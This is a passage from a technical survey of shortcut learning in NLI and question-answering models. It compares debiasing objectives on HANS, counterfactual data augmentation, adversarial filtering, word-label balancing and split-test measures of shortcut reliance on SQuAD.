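The length treatment produced the biggest loss, 6.9 points on HANS. A model kept from using length might rely more on overlap, but this explanation is doubtful because the length classifier was right only 41.3% of the time, about 6 points better than always choosing the most common label. A bias model that weak should give most examples similar weights and change little, yet MNLI accuracy also fell by about 3 points. Each figure is the median of three runs, so chance or a training problem could have contributed.

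Combining the treatments was harder here than in the experiment by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Multiplying all three bias models into a product of experts lowered accuracy on HANS to 61.5%, and multiplying the three sets of weights lowered it to 54.6%. The difference may come from including length, which lowered HANS accuracy on its own. Combining the predictions of the three separately reweighted models worked better. Accuracy reached 72.5% on HANS and fell below the untreated model's on only one of the other challenge sets. But combining several models often raises accuracy anyway, and the comparison doesn't include a combination of three untreated BERTs.

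Changes that were not aimed at a particular shortcut gave more consistent results. Adding paraphrased hypotheses to the training data raised the HANS score by 2.7 points and lowered the score on only one challenge set, SNLI Hard, by 0.1 points. Training RoBERTa-base on four NLI datasets together instead of MNLI alone raised its average over the challenge sets from 77.8% to 80.7%. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large raised the average more, from 72.4% to 81.5%, and improved every category. Gains on HANS can therefore come with gains on other sets, but in these experiments better pretraining produced both more reliably than methods that targeted word overlap.

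### Rare counterexamples in the training data

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) suggest in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretrained models do better on HANS because they seem able to generalize from a few counterexamples in the training data. They count 727 MNLI training pairs, less than 0.2% of the total, in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis doesn't follow. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched sentences differently.)

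To test this, they sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and retrained the models without the pairs that had the most overlap. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models scored near chance on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn from counterexamples, but had not taught them to ignore overlap when there were no counterexamples to learn from.

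Gains might not transfer because reweighting and similar objectives make more use of the examples that contradict the targeted shortcut, and those examples may contain little evidence against other shortcuts. The same limitation applies within HANS. About 85% of the 727 pairs are counterexamples to the lexical overlap heuristic, which leaves only about 110 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on related datasets alongside MNLI, its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5% on lexical overlap pairs but only from 52.7% to 53.1% on subsequence pairs. Its overall HANS score was 68.2%, close to those of the reweighted models above, whose gains were on subsequence and constituent pairs instead.

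Counterexamples to similar shortcuts can differ in how hard they are to learn from. HANS tests reliance on word overlap in NLI, and PAWS tests it in paraphrase detection with longer and more complex sentences. After training on the corresponding task, RoBERTa-large scored 14.6 points higher than BERT-base on HANS but only 3.4 points higher on PAWS. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS, but reaching 90% on PAWS was difficult.

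### Random seeds and unstable baselines

McCoy, Min and Linzen found that BERT models that differ only in their random seed can have nearly identical MNLI scores and very different HANS scores. Utama and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues both cite this finding as their reason for averaging several runs. In *Mind the Trade-off*, the untreated model's standard deviation over five runs was 1.1 points on HANS and 0.3 on MNLI. Tu and colleagues report 3.4 points on HANS and 0.1 on MNLI, although another table in their paper gives 0.2 for the same HANS result.

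Treated models' scores can vary more between runs than those of untreated models. In *Mind the Trade-off*, learned-mixin raised HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 64.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points after treatment. With five runs of each model, the true gain could plausibly be from about 1 to 6 points. The 8.0-point gain from confidence regularization, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points after treatment, is much more certain. Most of the changes on untargeted tests are smaller than the uncertainty in learned-mixin's gain, and many are reported without any measure of variation.

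A stable overall score can also hide unstable behavior. Scores with debiased focal loss had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on HANS as a whole, but 9.2 points on the constituent pairs where the heuristic misleads. A run that answers "entailment" less often gains on those pairs and loses on the others, so the average barely changes.

A treated model also needs a baseline trained in the same way, because the HANS scores of untreated models can differ by as much as most mitigation methods raise them. Tu and colleagues report that McCoy and colleagues' original BERT scored 53.8% on HANS, while their own BERT-base averaged 62.5%. They credit longer training, since HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass over the data, long after MNLI accuracy had leveled off. Longer training can't be the full explanation, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' untreated model averaged 61.9% after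 only three passes.

### Tuning on the challenge set

HANS has no separate development set, and some researchers tuned their methods on its test scores. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that doing so raised the HANS score of debiased focal loss from 69.3%, with the default $\gamma = 2$, to 72.0%, with $\gamma = 3$, the best of five values they tried. MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%. They tuned on HANS only for a fair comparison with learned-mixin +H, which Clark and colleagues had also tuned on HANS.

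Clark and colleagues were following earlier work on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. One of their test sets for that task deliberately changes which answers are common. For questions beginning "What sport", the usual answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A method can score higher on such a test just by avoiding the usual training answers, and tuning on the test set helps set how strongly it avoids them. Learned-mixin raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, and the version tuned on the test set reached 52.1%. Utama and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2020) for the general danger that optimizing for one challenge set may bias a model in other unwanted directions.

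Tuning on HANS doesn't account for all the gains there. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues chose their settings using only training data, and their debiased models still gained between 5.3 and 8.2 points. The most doubtful comparisons are those where the methods' scores differ only slightly and only one method had its settings chosen on HANS.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

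Recent papers test more widely, but seldom in a way that isolates transfer from one shortcut to another. UNMASK (2026), for example, targets many patterns at once. DBR, which masks influential words during training, left BERT-base's MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.5% and raised its accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% and on MNLI-hard from 77.0% to 78.8%. Li and colleagues don't aim DBR at either shortcut, so a gain on both sets is encouraging, although they give no standard deviations. Their comparison also shows that earlier work rarely checked both sets, since only one of the eight earlier methods it lists with HANS scores also has an MNLI-hard score. That method gained 2.3 points on HANS but scored 0.2 points below untreated BERT on MNLI-hard.

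InterpoLated Learning, or InterpoLL, changes the model's internal representations. Korakakis and colleagues first use TinyBERT to divide the training data into examples it gets right, which they call majority examples, and examples it gets wrong, which they call minority examples. During training, they mix each majority example's representation with that of a random minority example with the same label:

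$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\,f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ and $f(x_j)$ are the representations of the majority and minority examples, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always keeps at least half the weight. Mixing should make the shortcut a less reliable guide to the label, while features common to both examples remain useful.

They compared it with nine older methods, all using BERT-base and five random seeds. They tested on HANS and on stress tests that add distractions, such as "and true is true" or spelling errors, to ordinary MNLI examples. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

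| Method | MNLI | HANS | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.9% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 61.9% |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7% | 71.9% | 62.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1% | 71.8% | 62.8% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 84.4% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| TinyBERT bias model | 83.8% | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.5% |

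All nine older methods raised HANS scores by 7 to 10 points, while their stress-test scores changed by between −1.0 and +0.2, which is within the variation between seeds. This is the clearest evidence that a model can improve substantially on HANS without becoming more robust in general. Because none of the stress-test scores fell far, it is also evidence that the methods didn't create severe failures elsewhere, at least in anything the stress tests measure.

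InterpoLL gained 3.6 points on the stress tests, so a method can improve on more than one challenge set. The stress tests include one for word overlap and one for negation, but Korakakis and colleagues report a combined score, which doesn't show which tests improved.

The GLUE-X benchmark tests models on data from sources other than their training data. On it, InterpoLL raised the accuracy of models trained on MNLI from 68.7% to 71.5%, and the TinyBERT bias model raised it to 68.9%. InterpoLL also helped larger models, though less. It added between 4.4 and 6.6 points on HANS in eight models from GPT-2 medium to T5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, compared with 13.2 points for BERT-base.

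## Changing the training data instead of the training objective

Most of the methods compared so far keep the training examples and change the loss. Researchers can also change the examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. They have tried editing examples until the label changes, deleting examples that are too easy, and balancing how often individual words appear with each label. Any of these can weaken one shortcut while leaving another in place or strengthening it.

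### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds edited copies of training examples to the data. Each edit changes as little as possible while making a different label correct. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to write such edits for film reviews and for SNLI. For SNLI, a worker rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. One premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its hypotheses include:

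| Version | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The man has no glasses. | Contradiction |
| Edited | The man wears glasses. | Entailment |
| Edited | The man wears bifocals. | Neutral |

In a separate task, workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. For example, the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool" follows from a premise about a woman cutting something with scissors, but no longer follows if the premise is rewritten so that she is reading about scissors.

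Any text the workers leave unchanged now appears under more than one label. In the original film reviews, "romantic" was correlated with positive labels and "horror" with negative ones. Workers could reverse a review's verdict without changing either word, so both words appeared in positive and negative copies, and simple classifiers stopped relying on them.

Kaushik and colleagues started with about 1,700 SNLI pairs and collected four edits of each. They trained BERT on the resulting 8,300 pairs and compared it with BERT trained on ordinary SNLI data.

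| Training data | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 ordinary pairs and their edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

Compared with an equal amount of ordinary data, training on the edited data raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary pairs by 4. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 44.0% on ordinary pairs when trained on the edited data, instead of 60.2%, so clues in the hypothesis had become less useful. But the edited training and test pairs came from the same collection process, so some of the gain may come from the model learning how these workers edit.

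The sentiment results are better evidence because they include tests on data from other sources. With 3,400 training reviews in each case, replacing half of the ordinary reviews with edited ones raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Kaushik and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for NLI.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa-base on the same 8,300 pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone, with 20 runs in each round of training. On MNLI, models trained on the edited data did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On a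 stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, they did worse than both other groups, so adding edits to the original pairs had made the model less robust to negation.

Edited copies also repeat most of the original wording. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary data of the same size. Huang and colleagues assume, based on earlier work, that editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one. If so, there is little reason to pay for edits as training data.

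### Edits that cover only some core features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why edits can fail even when every label is correct. A task usually has several core features, and an edit typically changes only one of them. The others stay the same when the label changes, so a model learns to ignore them. For example, changing "eating" to "drinking" in a hypothesis about two children turns an entailment into a contradiction. The verb predicts the label but the number "two" doesn't, so a model trained on many such edits may miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

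They analyze this with a linear model in which the shortcut and the core features together are equally strong predictors. Let $a$ be the share of the core features' strength (their squared average values) that belongs to the edited ones. The test data make the shortcut uninformative, and the error is the average squared difference from a model that uses only the core features. Solving their equations gives

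$$\text{error}_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{edited}} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

Editing every core feature brings the error to zero. If the edits cover less than half of the core features' strength, the error is larger than with no edits. Joshi and He state a higher threshold, about 0.77, but the definitions in their paper give 0.5.

To test the idea on real data, they sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each edited training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edits, and the ordinary set had 1,400 SNLI pairs. The columns give accuracy on different types of test edit.

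| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

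Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered accuracy on negation changes by 14. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they cover many kinds of change. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, where training on word replacements helped with all five types of edit tested.

When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and added one type of edit at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types grew. Collecting more edits from the same process did not have the same benefit. Beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary SNLI data gave better results on MNLI than edited data. RoBERTa scored 70.0% when trained on the full edited set and 73.8% when trained on ordinary data, while the weaker BERT scored about the same either way (60.2% and 59.7%). Joshi and He suggest that a better-pretrained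 model already learns from the varied but rare evidence in ordinary data, so the edits add less.

The edits made the hypothesis less informative overall, but they also strengthened known shortcuts, including negation, one of the best known in NLI. When workers turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they most often inserted into the hypothesis. Negated hypotheses were therefore contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original pairs. Pairs with high word overlap were also more often entailments. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis is negated but doesn't contradict the premise, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data. On the negation stress test, it fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

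### Unintended bias in hate-speech detection

In moderation tasks, this kind of error can affect the people a classifier is meant to protect. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) compares sexism and hate-speech classifiers trained with and without edited posts. Edits made up about half of the hate-speech training posts and a quarter of the sexism training posts. The sexism edits were all sexist posts that workers had made non-sexist. Sen and colleagues tested the classifiers on tweets that mention gender or other identities, and on HateCheck, a test suite that includes many harmless uses of identity terms. The table gives BERT's results with ordinary data, then with edited data. Macro F1 is an overall accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight.

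| Task | Test set | False positives | False negatives | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Tweets with identity terms | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Sexism | Tweets with gendered words | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% | 0.67 → 0.88 |
| Sexism | HateCheck, women only | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% | 0.49 → 0.53 |

Overall performance improved every time, but the false-positive rate rose in three of the four comparisons and more than doubled for sexism in tweets. If a worker makes a sexist post harmless by removing a gendered word, that word distinguishes the two copies, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of sexism. Part of the increase may also come from models flagging more posts of every kind, since false negatives fell too. False-positive rates on posts without identity terms would help separate these explanations.

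Training on edits that changed identity or gender words tended to produce the most false positives. Mixing in other edits, such as added negations, reduced the problem without lowering F1. The one improvement in the table fits this pattern, because 55% of the hate-speech edits changed words that express emotion. The model trained on those edits correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" that the ordinary model had flagged.

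### Filtering out easy examples

Filtering needs no new text. AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), deletes examples whose labels a simple classifier can predict too reliably. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
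2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, provided they exceed a threshold, and repeat until few examples exceed it or the data reach a minimum size.

As with a weak bias model, nobody has to name a shortcut, but the easy examples disappear entirely instead of losing weight.

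On SNLI, filtering left 182,000 of 550,000 examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the filtered set, on the full set, and on a random sample the same size as the filtered set.

| Test | Full data | Random sample | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap misleads | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, subsequence misleads | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, constituent misleads | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
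| Diagnostic set, world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| Stress tests, antonyms and numbers | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Models trained on the filtered data scored higher on HANS than models trained on three times as much unfiltered data, although the constituent score had a standard deviation of 15 points across five seeds. Le Bras and colleagues report only the half of HANS on which the heuristics mislead, so some of the gain could come from models answering "entailment" less often. On other tests, scores changed slightly in both directions. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.0% on stress tests with distracting phrases, and the diagnostic score for sentence structure fell from 72.6 to 69.9. Results on *Adversarial NLI* were more encouraging. After further training on each of its three rounds, the model first trained on filtered data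 scored 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points higher than the one first trained on full data.

Filtering also removes examples that are easy for reasons other than shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training examples, and applied the same filter to the test examples. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. The loss of data can also outweigh the benefit of filtering. An image classifier trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset.

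### Balancing words against labels

AFLite leaves the choice of what to remove to a classifier. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a rule instead. They argue that in any task requiring language understanding, no single word should reveal anything about the label by itself. For a word $x_i$ and a task with $k$ equally common labels, the data should satisfy

$$P(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{k}$$

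Any departure from this is an artifact. Even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews counts as one, because the word can follow a negation or be used sarcastically. The link may help a classifier, but in their view it reflects how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review, while understanding a sentence requires working out how its words combine.

*Competency Problems* models artifacts as the result of selective rejection during data collection. Suppose two labels are equally likely, but the collector discards a fraction $r$ of the examples that pair "amazing" with a negative label. The share of "amazing" examples that are positive is then $1/(2-r)$, or 67% when $r$ is one half. Collecting more data in the same way makes this imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it.

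To find such words in SNLI, Gardner and colleagues compute

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the word's $n$ occurrences that carry a given label. Suppose a word carries one label 36% of the time. With 100 occurrences, $z$ is about 0.6, which is easily chance. With 10,000 it is about 5.7, which is significant even after correcting for SNLI's 28,000 different words. The test flags many common words with slight imbalances that earlier searches missed, such as "for" and "to" in neutral examples.

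Models seem to pick up these small imbalances. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. Words with a high $z$ for a label raised that label's average probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with words with a low $z$. They caution that such inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect what the model does with a word in context.

### How far should balancing go?

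Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that a single word can mislead but object that the same argument applies to pairs of words, and then to longer phrases. Their example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Counting how often each word and each pair occurs under each label gives:

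| Feature | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| very | 1 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 1 |
| bad | 1 | 1 |
| very good | 1 | 0 |
| very bad | 0 | 1 |
| not good | 0 | 1 |
| not bad | 1 | 0 |

Every word is balanced, but a model can still label all four phrases correctly by memorizing word pairs. It would then misjudge "not very good", which contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing in the data to predict the label. The same thing always happens when every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes all the shortcuts and still leaves enough to learn from.

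Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. When a text leaves something out, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy. Perfectly balanced data would contain as many unhappy recipients as happy ones, so a model could not learn the default. Schwartz and Stanovsky still think partial balancing is useful, but would rather have models recognize when the context is insufficient and either ask for more or decline to answer.

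*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes two properties that people in this dispute tend to conflate. A feature is uninformative if knowing it does not help to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing that feature leaves the correct label the same. In "The pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if the reviewers happen to like pizza. Only "pizza" is a shortcut in the sense used here, because replacing it with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does.

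Whether a feature predicts the label is separate from whether changing it would change the label. Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 10% criticize it, 10% praise sushi and 40% criticize sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label 80% of the time, although swapping the dish would not change the sentiment. Now suppose negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, and each adjective is negated half the time. Neither "delicious" nor "wasn't" then predicts the label alone, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Balance across labels is therefore a poor test of whether a feature belongs to the task. Eisenstein recommends targeting features that predict the label but don't affect it, and identifying them takes knowledge of the task.

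Negation in NLI is hard to classify under this distinction. "Never" predicts contradiction partly because of workers' habits, but adding or removing it often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that matter to the label but don't determine it are more common in language tasks than features like "pizza". Training can't aim to make a model ignore words that matter in this way.

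### Do models lose the bias when the data do?

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to balance thousands of words at once. They weighted the training examples so that, for each of these words, the total weight of the examples containing it would be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. They did this for SNLI, MNLI, QQP (deciding whether two questions are duplicates) and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question). The table shows the average distance from an even spread, first for single words and then for 200 randomly chosen two-word sequences that the weighting did not target.

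| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before → after | Two-word sequences, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | Not measured |

The weighting reduced single-word imbalances on three datasets but did not eliminate them. On MNLI, which was already well balanced, it made them worse, so Serrano and colleagues dropped that dataset. On the other three, reducing the single-word imbalances made two-word sequences more predictive of the labels, which is consistent with Schwartz and Stanovsky's example.

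They then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data. For each of the words most strongly linked to a label, they separated test examples with that label from the rest. They pooled the results over all the words and tested whether accuracy was higher on the examples with the usual label. Before weighting, the evidence of bias on SNLI was overwhelming, with p-values of $10^{-23}$ or smaller in three runs. After weighting, the p-values were around $10^{-14}$, which is still overwhelming. On QQP, the largest p-value rose from about $10^{-17}$ to $10^{-5}$. The QNLI models showed only modest evidence of bias before weighting and none afterwards.

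These p-values show that bias remained on SNLI and QQP, but not how large it was or how much it shrank. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for other reasons, which would lower accuracy on them even in an unbiased model. Pretraining doesn't explain the bias, because older networks trained from scratch on the weighted data had it too, including on QNLI.

One likely reason is a shortage of counterexamples. In SNLI's training data, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. For all three labels to count equally, each of those 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. A model can fit 13 heavily weighted examples without learning how "nobody" works in general. Serrano and colleagues also suggest that models learned the bias through the two-word sequences. That would be a form of displacement, but they measured these sequences only in the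 data, not in the models' predictions.

### Language models as editors

A language model can easily write new counterexamples, while reweighting can only reuse those already in the dataset. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, combined model-written counterexamples with balanced sampling. He picked the 20 two-word sequences most closely linked to SNLI's labels, such as "nobody is", and had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rewrite the premises of examples containing them so that the label changed. The hypothesis stayed the same, so each sequence appeared once with its usual label and once with another. Two models, including gpt-5-mini itself, had to approve every edit.

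This produced 14,631 edited pairs, which Román Jaimes used to retrain an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI. The main measure was consistency, the share of test cases in which the model got both the original and its edited version right. It rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Retraining on only the selected pairs and their edits lowered ordinary SNLI accuracy from 89.4% to 84.1%. Adding an equal number of SNLI pairs, randomly chosen anew for each pass, kept it at 88.4%.

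The 468 edited test pairs came from the same process as the training edits, so the gain may not extend to other shortcuts, and the process could even strengthen some. It never produced a neutral example, so any sign of machine editing would rule out that label. For entailments, the instructions called for a premise that would "explicitly confirm the details in the Hypothesis", which encourages word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. Evaluating the retrained model on HANS would show whether the edits strengthened that shortcut.

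*CoBA* (2025) generates text to counter several biases together, including gender bias, and reports better results in-distribution and out-of-distribution. *SALAD* (2025) uses counterfactuals written by language models as contrasting examples, alongside variants that preserve a sentence's structure. It reports gains on new datasets. The automatic rewrites in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) also improved BERT's score on HANS.

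These results are more favorable than those of 2020 and 2021, but they do not establish that wider coverage is the cause, because extra text or a different training method could also improve performance on new data. The clearest evidence for coverage is still Joshi and He's experiment, which varied the types of human edit while keeping the amount of data fixed. A similar experiment with machine-written edits would need to compare them with an equal amount of ordinary data and include challenge sets for shortcuts the edits did not target.

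More edits also mean more chances for mistakes, and even a few faulty edits can be a problem when the model still has other shortcuts available. An edit with the right label can also change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this in reward models, which score answers to train a language model. The method uses a language model to improve or worsen one quality of an answer at a time. Because this may also change irrelevant features, the method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question, where neither is better, and labels them as ties.

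## Measuring reliance by splitting a test set, and why other datasets can mislead

A mitigation method can raise a model's accuracy on a dataset from another source, called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, without reducing its use of the targeted shortcut. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024) tested this for question answering by measuring how much each model relied on a shortcut in an ordinary test set and comparing that reliance with the model's OOD accuracy. Some mitigation methods improved one and worsened the other.

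The task was extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a given passage. Most of the models were trained on SQuAD, a 2016 dataset with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages.

### The split test

The split test needs no new questions. It sorts existing ones by how well a shortcut works on them:

1. Write a heuristic, a small program that gives every test question a number. For the shortcut "the answer is near words from the question", the number is how many words separate the answer from the nearest question word.
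2. Choose a threshold and divide the questions into those below it and those above it.
3. Draw 800 questions at random from one group and record the model's accuracy. Do this 100 times, then repeat the process for the other group. (Statisticians call this bootstrapping.)
4. For each group, find the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies. Subtract the top of the weaker group's range from the bottom of the stronger group's range.
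5. Try other thresholds and keep the one that gives the largest result.

If $E^{\downarrow}$ and $E^{\uparrow}$ are the bottom and top of a group's range, the measured gap is

$$\text{gap} = \max\left(0,\; E_1^{\downarrow}-E_2^{\uparrow},\; E_2^{\downarrow}-E_1^{\uparrow}\right)$$

Suppose a model answers 85% of questions correctly when the answer is within seven words of a question word, and 75% when it is farther away. With 800 questions per draw, the accuracy ranges would be about 82.5% to 87.5% and 72% to 78%. The measured gap is the distance between these ranges, 82.5 − 78 = 4.5 points, which is less than half of the actual 10-point difference.

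The result is therefore a lower bound on reliance, and a model with a gap of zero may still use the shortcut. In this example, any difference below about 5.5 points would count as zero. An untested threshold might also give a larger gap.

The gap can also shrink because the model gets worse at the easy questions. If a treatment lowered accuracy on the easy questions from 85% to 78% and left accuracy on the hard ones at 75%, the gap would shrink without any improvement on the hard questions. Mikula and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the harder group alongside the gap.

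Another problem is that some questions are harder for everyone. For example, it is hard to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. SQuAD's test questions come with answers from three people, so Mikula and colleagues ran the split test on those people too, scoring their answers against one another's. They used the smallest gap as a human baseline. Only the part of a model's gap above this baseline suggests that the model uses a shortcut.

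### Seven shortcuts in SQuAD

Mikula and colleagues took five shortcuts from earlier research and added two of their own: the number of matching names and the answer's position relative to the question's subject. The table gives the gaps for BERT-base and people, in percentage points. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one.

| What the heuristic measures | BERT-base | People |
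|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Distance between the answer and the nearest question word | 8.6 | 0.3 |
| Similarity of the question's and answer's keywords | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Number of names in the passage of the type the question asks for | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Number of words the question shares with the passage | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Position of the answer relative to the question's subject | 1.0 | 0.0 |
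| Which sentence contains the answer | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BERT's largest gap is on answer length, but people show an even larger one, so this gap is poor evidence of a shortcut. Word distance is the clearest shortcut here. Only 1,651 of the 10,570 test questions are in its harder group, so a model can do badly on them and still have a good overall score.

The last row contrasts with the experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, in which BERT relied most on the first sentence of a passage. Every training question in those experiments could be solved using that sentence. Ordinary SQuAD questions support the shortcut less consistently, which may be why BERT learned to use it less.

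Better-pretrained models generally had smaller gaps and higher OOD scores. Averaged over the seven shortcuts, the gap was 4.0 points for BERT-base, 2.8 for RoBERTa-large and 2.2 for people. The OOD score, an average F1 over three other datasets, was 47.9 for BERT-base and 58.3 for RoBERTa-large. F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the accepted one. T5-large was an exception. It had the highest OOD score (61.3) but a slightly larger gap (3.0) than RoBERTa-large.

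### Mitigation can change the gap and OOD accuracy differently

Mikula and colleagues then used three methods to try to reduce BERT-base's reliance on each shortcut except sentence position. The first, resampling, repeats training questions from the smaller group until both groups are the same size. The other two, learned-mixin and confidence regularization, both need a bias model, so the team trained a BERT-base network from scratch on only the questions in the easier group.

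They tested the 18 treated models on three out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets: NaturalQuestions (real search queries), TriviaQA (trivia questions), and AdversarialQA (questions people wrote to defeat a model). Each cell below shows the gap for the targeted shortcut after treatment, then the change in average F1 on the OOD datasets.

| Targeted shortcut | Untreated gap | Resampling | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
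|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 12.5 | 6.9, OOD −2.7 | 0.9, OOD −8.0 | 11.2, OOD +2.4 |
| Word distance | 8.6 | 6.7, OOD +0.6 | 9.3, OOD −1.3 | 9.7, OOD +2.8 |
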